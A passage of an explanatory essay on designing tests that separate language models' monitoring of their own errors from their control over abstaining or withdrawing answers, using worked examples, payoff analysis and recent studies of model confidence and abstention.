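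Models also have advantages over patients, who change between tests, often because they recover. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* cites a fall in the rate of denied paralysis from 44% to 20% with time since the injury. A model with fixed weights can answer the same question a hundred times in separate conversations without recovering or remembering its earlier answers. Researchers do not always repeat their questions, however. Some conditions in Cacioli's battery had only ten questions, each asked once.

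Researchers can also read and change a model's activations, as when they steered Gemma towards high or low confidence. They can damage two copies of one model in different ways, so the assumption that both started out the same is true.

Lesions are still difficult to interpret. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a systematic attempt to damage a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations usually do not reveal what parts a system has. With a language model, however, researchers can test a proposed explanation by intervening again.

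Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on unanswerable questions come closest to this ideal. Models answered more often without the components that promote abstention, but their scores still separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well. This is good evidence that a model's readiness to answer can change while its information about the question stays mostly intact. A double dissociation would also require another lesion that destroys the information but leaves the readiness to answer unchanged.

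## Designing tests that separate monitoring from control

Nguyen and colleagues could switch off parts of the models they studied, but people who use commercial models usually see only what the models write and do. A single score for that behaviour may not distinguish between very different faults.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 300 wrong. After each answer, the system can flag it as doubtful, and then either keeps or withdraws it.

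| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 of 300 (80%) | 72 of 300 (24%) |
| Right answers flagged | 70 of 700 (10%) | 21 of 700 (3%) |
| Flagged answers withdrawn | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong answers withdrawn | 72 (24%) | 72 (24%) |
| Right answers withdrawn | 21 (3%) | 21 (3%) |

Both systems have a withdraw delta of 21 points, but for different reasons. System A notices most of its errors but seldom acts on its doubts, so it needs better control. System B acts on every doubt but misses most of its errors, so it needs better monitoring.

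The general formula shows why the delta cannot distinguish them. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers that a system flags and *f* the share of right answers that it flags. Let *a* be the share of flagged answers that it withdraws and *b* the share of unflagged answers that it withdraws. If withdrawals depend on correctness only through the flags, the system withdraws *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b* of its wrong answers and *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b* of its right ones. Subtracting gives

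withdraw delta = (*h* − *f*)(*a* − *b*).

The first bracket measures monitoring, and the second measures how closely withdrawals follow the flags. The product is 0.21 for both A (0.70 × 0.30) and B (0.21 × 1.00).

The formula fails if A decides which answers to withdraw using information that its flags leave out. A might, for instance, flag every answer below 60% confidence but withdraw only those below 20%. It would then keep flagged answers because its criterion for keeping answers is low, not because coupling is weak, and the answers it withdrew would be wrong more often than the flagged answers it kept. In the example, 77% of the answers in each group are wrong, so A does no better than chance at choosing which flagged answers to withdraw. Confidence ratings would make this easier to check than flags do.

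### Comparing reports with actions

To tell A from B, a tester needs the flags and the withdrawals for the same answers. Using different questions for each is risky, because the confidence ratings of Cacioli's models on one test did not predict how selectively the models withdrew answers on another.

The tester also needs to know which answers are right, because a report can predict an action without being accurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence before they knew they could abstain. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, ratings on a verbal scale predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities usually predicted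 choice and correctness about equally well.

A gap like this could arise because the models withheld every answer they had rated below some cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would give or withhold an answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence may partly express a readiness to stand by an answer, so agreement between the models' stated confidence and their actions is not enough to show good monitoring.

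The model's report and its action should also come from separate runs. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a confidence threshold, its token probabilities in that same run almost completely determined whether it abstained, because they already reflected the threshold. Probabilities from an earlier run, with no option to abstain, were a fairer measure of the confidence on which the model could base its decision.

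Asking for a report can also change the action, as it did for the people who chose to restudy more word pairs after judging their learning. This effect may be weaker in models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for confidence left accuracy unchanged and had no significant effect on the internal probabilities of instruction-tuned models, though it slightly changed those of base models. The paper did not test decisions to abstain.

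A careful test would use four runs for each question: the model only reports its confidence, only decides whether to withdraw its answer, reports and then decides, or decides and then reports. If the model withdraws answers more selectively after reporting its confidence, asking for the report has created some of the link between the two. The model should see the same original answer in every run, because it may otherwise answer differently. For example, GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of questions once it could abstain.

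Differences in difficulty can also distort comparisons of monitoring. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues estimate how well an ideal monitor would have to perform the task to produce a model's confidence ratings, then compare this with the model's actual performance. This helps separate monitoring from accuracy, but it doesn't test control because the model makes no decision about its answer.

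### Payoffs and simple policies

A test should state its payoffs, but Cacioli's battery did not specify what a withdrawal was worth. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% when the penalty is 3.

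Stated payoffs can still be too mild to make abstaining worthwhile. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the stated reward for a right answer is 4 points and the largest penalty for a wrong one is 2, although none of the options is right. Even at that penalty, a model needs only a one-in-three chance of being right to break even, so a model that assumes one of three options is right can guess at random without expecting a loss.

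Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent overconfidence or underconfidence may be the best policy for someone with particular rewards or goals. The tester should therefore also score confidence ratings, using a rule under which honest ratings earn the highest expected score, and explain the rule to the model.

Varying the payoffs shows whether a model takes them into account. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study withheld more answers when the penalty for a wrong one was heavier. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models still answered almost every question and that their stated confidence changed little.

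A high rate of abstention can be just as misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Without the instruction, some versions declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

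The tester should also compare each model with policies that need no monitoring, such as keeping every answer, because an ordinary accuracy score gives full marks to models that never withdraw anything. The next table shows how several policies score when applied to the two systems, with one point for each right answer.

| Policy | Score if errors lose 1 point | Score if errors lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|
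| Keep every answer | 400 | −200 |
| Withdraw every answer | 0 | 0 |
| A or B as they are | 451 | −5 |
| A, if it withdrew everything it flagged | 570 | 450 |

At the higher penalty, both systems do slightly worse than a system that withdraws every answer. A could do far better by using the flags it already has, but B could not, because the answers it leaves unflagged are right just under 75% of the time.

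At a threshold of 75%, all 12 of Moon's versions scored below a policy of always abstaining. That alone does not show that they decided badly, because they were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer. A test can also compare the model with a policy that withdraws the same number of answers, starting with those that have the lowest confidence. If that policy scores much higher, the model is not making full use of its confidence signal.

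### Useful actions, repeated trials and reminders

A model can fail to act on a doubt because nothing it can do would help. Nelson and Leonesio's learners spent longer on hard items and gained almost nothing, and correcting the faulty instructions in Fukui's contract reviews barely improved the results. A tester can check whether an action helps by assigning it at random. If the action is asking for a hint, she would give hints on a random half of the questions, measure where they raise accuracy, and then see whether the model asks for hints on those questions.

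Games can serve the same purpose. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games. To save money, the program ends a game as soon as the player can no longer win. A useful side effect is that a model can still win whenever it has to choose a move.

Testers also need to repeat their measurements, because the coupling measure in the OCD research had a reliability of only 0.43 between sessions. By the standard formula, averaging five sessions would raise that to about 0.79. Cacioli's reliability of 0.68 for the battery compares one half of the tasks with the other, not one run with another. If a model's output has no randomness, repeating the same prompt gives the same answer, so the tester has to vary the wording or the order of the options.

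The grading can be unreliable too. Two of Moon's main conclusions changed when a simple rule-based program replaced a language model as grader, although the program was less accurate.

A self-report can be highly reliable but false. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves were almost perfectly stable across separate conversations, with correlations of at least 0.965. The scales reliably measure how a model describes itself, but as the title indicates, its behaviour can differ from that description.

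Some trials should give no hint that doubt is relevant, because an examiner's questions can supply the control that a patient with frontal lobe damage lacks at home. The tester can then mention the option to abstain, and finally ask directly about confidence. If behaviour improves at the last step, the model can use its doubts but does not do so unprompted. Reasoning models showed this pattern when they usually abstained once told to check for missing information. But when Wang and colleagues told their models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer, the instruction made almost no difference.

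### Changing confidence to test its effect

Metcalfe and Finn changed people's judgements of learning without changing their memory, and showed that these judgements affect what people study. The simplest equivalent for a model is to tell it how likely its answer is to be right, so that it no longer has to monitor anything.

Moon tested control separately on 50 questions by showing a model one of its own answers and stating the probability that it was correct, such as 80%. The model should then give that answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the 12 model versions averaged 0.037. A model that responded gradually to the threshold could score as low as 0.22, which is still far above that average. These small models therefore had a control problem that better monitoring would not have fixed.

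Researchers can test whether a model's own confidence affects its choices by steering its activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. Supplying the model with a probability does not show this. Steering can also change how cautious the model is at a given level of confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues attributed about a quarter of steering's effect to this change in caution.

A simpler method may work when researchers cannot access a model's activations. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports that approval, criticism and even irrelevant remarks raised models' stated confidence and weakened its relationship with their internal probabilities. A tester could add such remarks and see whether the model's decisions change along with its stated confidence. If only the stated confidence changes, it is probably not guiding the decisions. If both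 change, the remarks may have affected each separately.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Tests of monitoring and control may soon become part of broader benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for comparing AI systems with people on ten mental faculties. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match the full range of human mental abilities.

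Two of the faculties are metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes knowledge of one's own abilities, monitoring (such as noticing errors) and control (such as correcting them or changing strategy). Executive functions include keeping a goal in mind, planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. According to the framework, metacognitive control is "sometimes considered an executive function". A clear division is useful because researchers often use "metacognition" for any case of reflecting on an answer and revising it, according to the review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026).

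For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues want to give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both would get the same instructions, response format and tools, and the system's score would be the percentage of the adults it outperforms. The comparison with people would help to interpret gaps between knowing and doing, because healthy people also ignore some of their doubts.

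Testing monitoring and control separately could hide the link between them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a Google hackathon for designing tests, with separate tracks for metacognition and executive functions. Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. In one of its games, Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake" but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building, although it could still have recovered by gathering gold.

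Haiku might gain points on a metacognition test for noticing the mistake and lose points on an executive functions test for persisting. Neither score would show that Haiku had noticed the mistake and repeated it in the same turn. Systems A and B could also get the same metacognition score, because a single score averages monitoring with control. Reporting monitoring, control and the coupling between them for the same items would avoid both problems.

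Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and leave tendencies for later work. This omits much of what matters here, because people who ignored the plus or minus sign were able to follow it.

### Reading the results and choosing a remedy

The four outcomes below assume that the payoffs made some withdrawals worthwhile.

| Do reports distinguish right from wrong answers? | Do decisions? | Likely explanation | Remedy |
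|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Monitoring guides action | Adjust the criterion if the model is too bold or too cautious |
| Yes | No | Control is weak | Train the decisions or add an external controller |
| No | Yes | Decisions use a signal that reports leave out | Improve the reports |
| No | No | There is no useful signal, or nothing uses it | Look for a signal, then improve it or teach the model to use it |

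Even if reports and decisions both distinguish right from wrong answers, the tester still has to check that decisions follow the reports item by item, because the two could rely on different information.

System A's results are close to the second outcome, as were those of the adults with OCD, whose accurate confidence did not guide their actions. Before concluding that control is weak, the tester should raise the penalty for errors to rule out a low criterion.

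The third outcome resembles patients who deny their paralysis but grip a tray near the middle. People who rely on the model's statements would be misled, and more training on decisions would not fix that. Steyvers and Peters describe research in which rewarding models for conveying their uncertainty accurately to a listener improved their stated confidence.

Supplying the probability is especially informative for the fourth outcome. A model that acts on it has working control and needs better signals, perhaps from a search tool or a program that checks its answers. System B is a milder case of this problem, because it acts on every flag but has too few useful ones. If a model ignores the supplied probability, better signals alone will not help.

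An external controller is often the quickest remedy for weak control. It applies a threshold to the model's confidence, so it always responds to changes in the stakes. The harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the model's ratings in a similar way to decide when to retry. But a controller's decisions are only as good as the confidence ratings it uses. Wang and colleagues applied the best threshold to ten models' stated confidence on very difficult questions, with penalties of at least 10 points. Every model's score improved, but all ten stayed below the zero they would have scored by never answering. Much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions.

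Calibrating the signal helps, but the calibration may not transfer between sets of questions. Moon asked models whether their answers were correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability they gave to "correct" into a realistic success rate. With calibration questions from the test itself, the controller clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, though its advantage at 75% was uncertain. With questions from a different factual set, the controller did worse than the instruction at 75%.

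Training on decisions can build control into the model, but it can also produce a fixed habit of answering or abstaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training a small Qwen model on maths problems with a penalty for wrong answers and no points for "I don't know". About 70% of the model's answers were right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. After training with a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. After training with four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

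Training at several thresholds may work better. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, at two thresholds, and it did not consistently follow other thresholds. After training at four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its responses still often departed from the rule used to train it.

Recording beliefs and actions together can show when training on decisions is no longer the right remedy. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes agents that keep a running statement of which answers they think are still possible, and a training method that uses these statements. In one set of tasks, when the agent without this training answered too early, its statement usually still named several answers, which suggests poor control. In another set, most of the trained agent's early answers followed an overconfident statement, so the agent was acting on mistaken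 beliefs.

### Whether the cause matters in deployment

A company deploying a model might object that only the model's behaviour matters, since customers never see the monitoring. This is correct for a choice between A and B at fixed stakes, because both withdraw the same numbers of right and wrong answers and so are equally useful. Burnell and colleagues also accept that tests of separate faculties cannot replace tests of the whole system in the setting where people will use it.

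The cause matters if the company wants to improve the system or use it for something riskier. If each error loses 3 points instead of 1, A can score 450 by acting on its existing flags, while B can do no better than withdraw everything. Paying to train B's decisions would be a waste, because it already acts on every flag it raises.

The company could add a controller to both systems without diagnosing them first, and keep it wherever it helped. This would be reasonable if controllers were cheap, and it would also test the cause, because a program that withdraws every flagged answer would raise A's score and leave B's unchanged.
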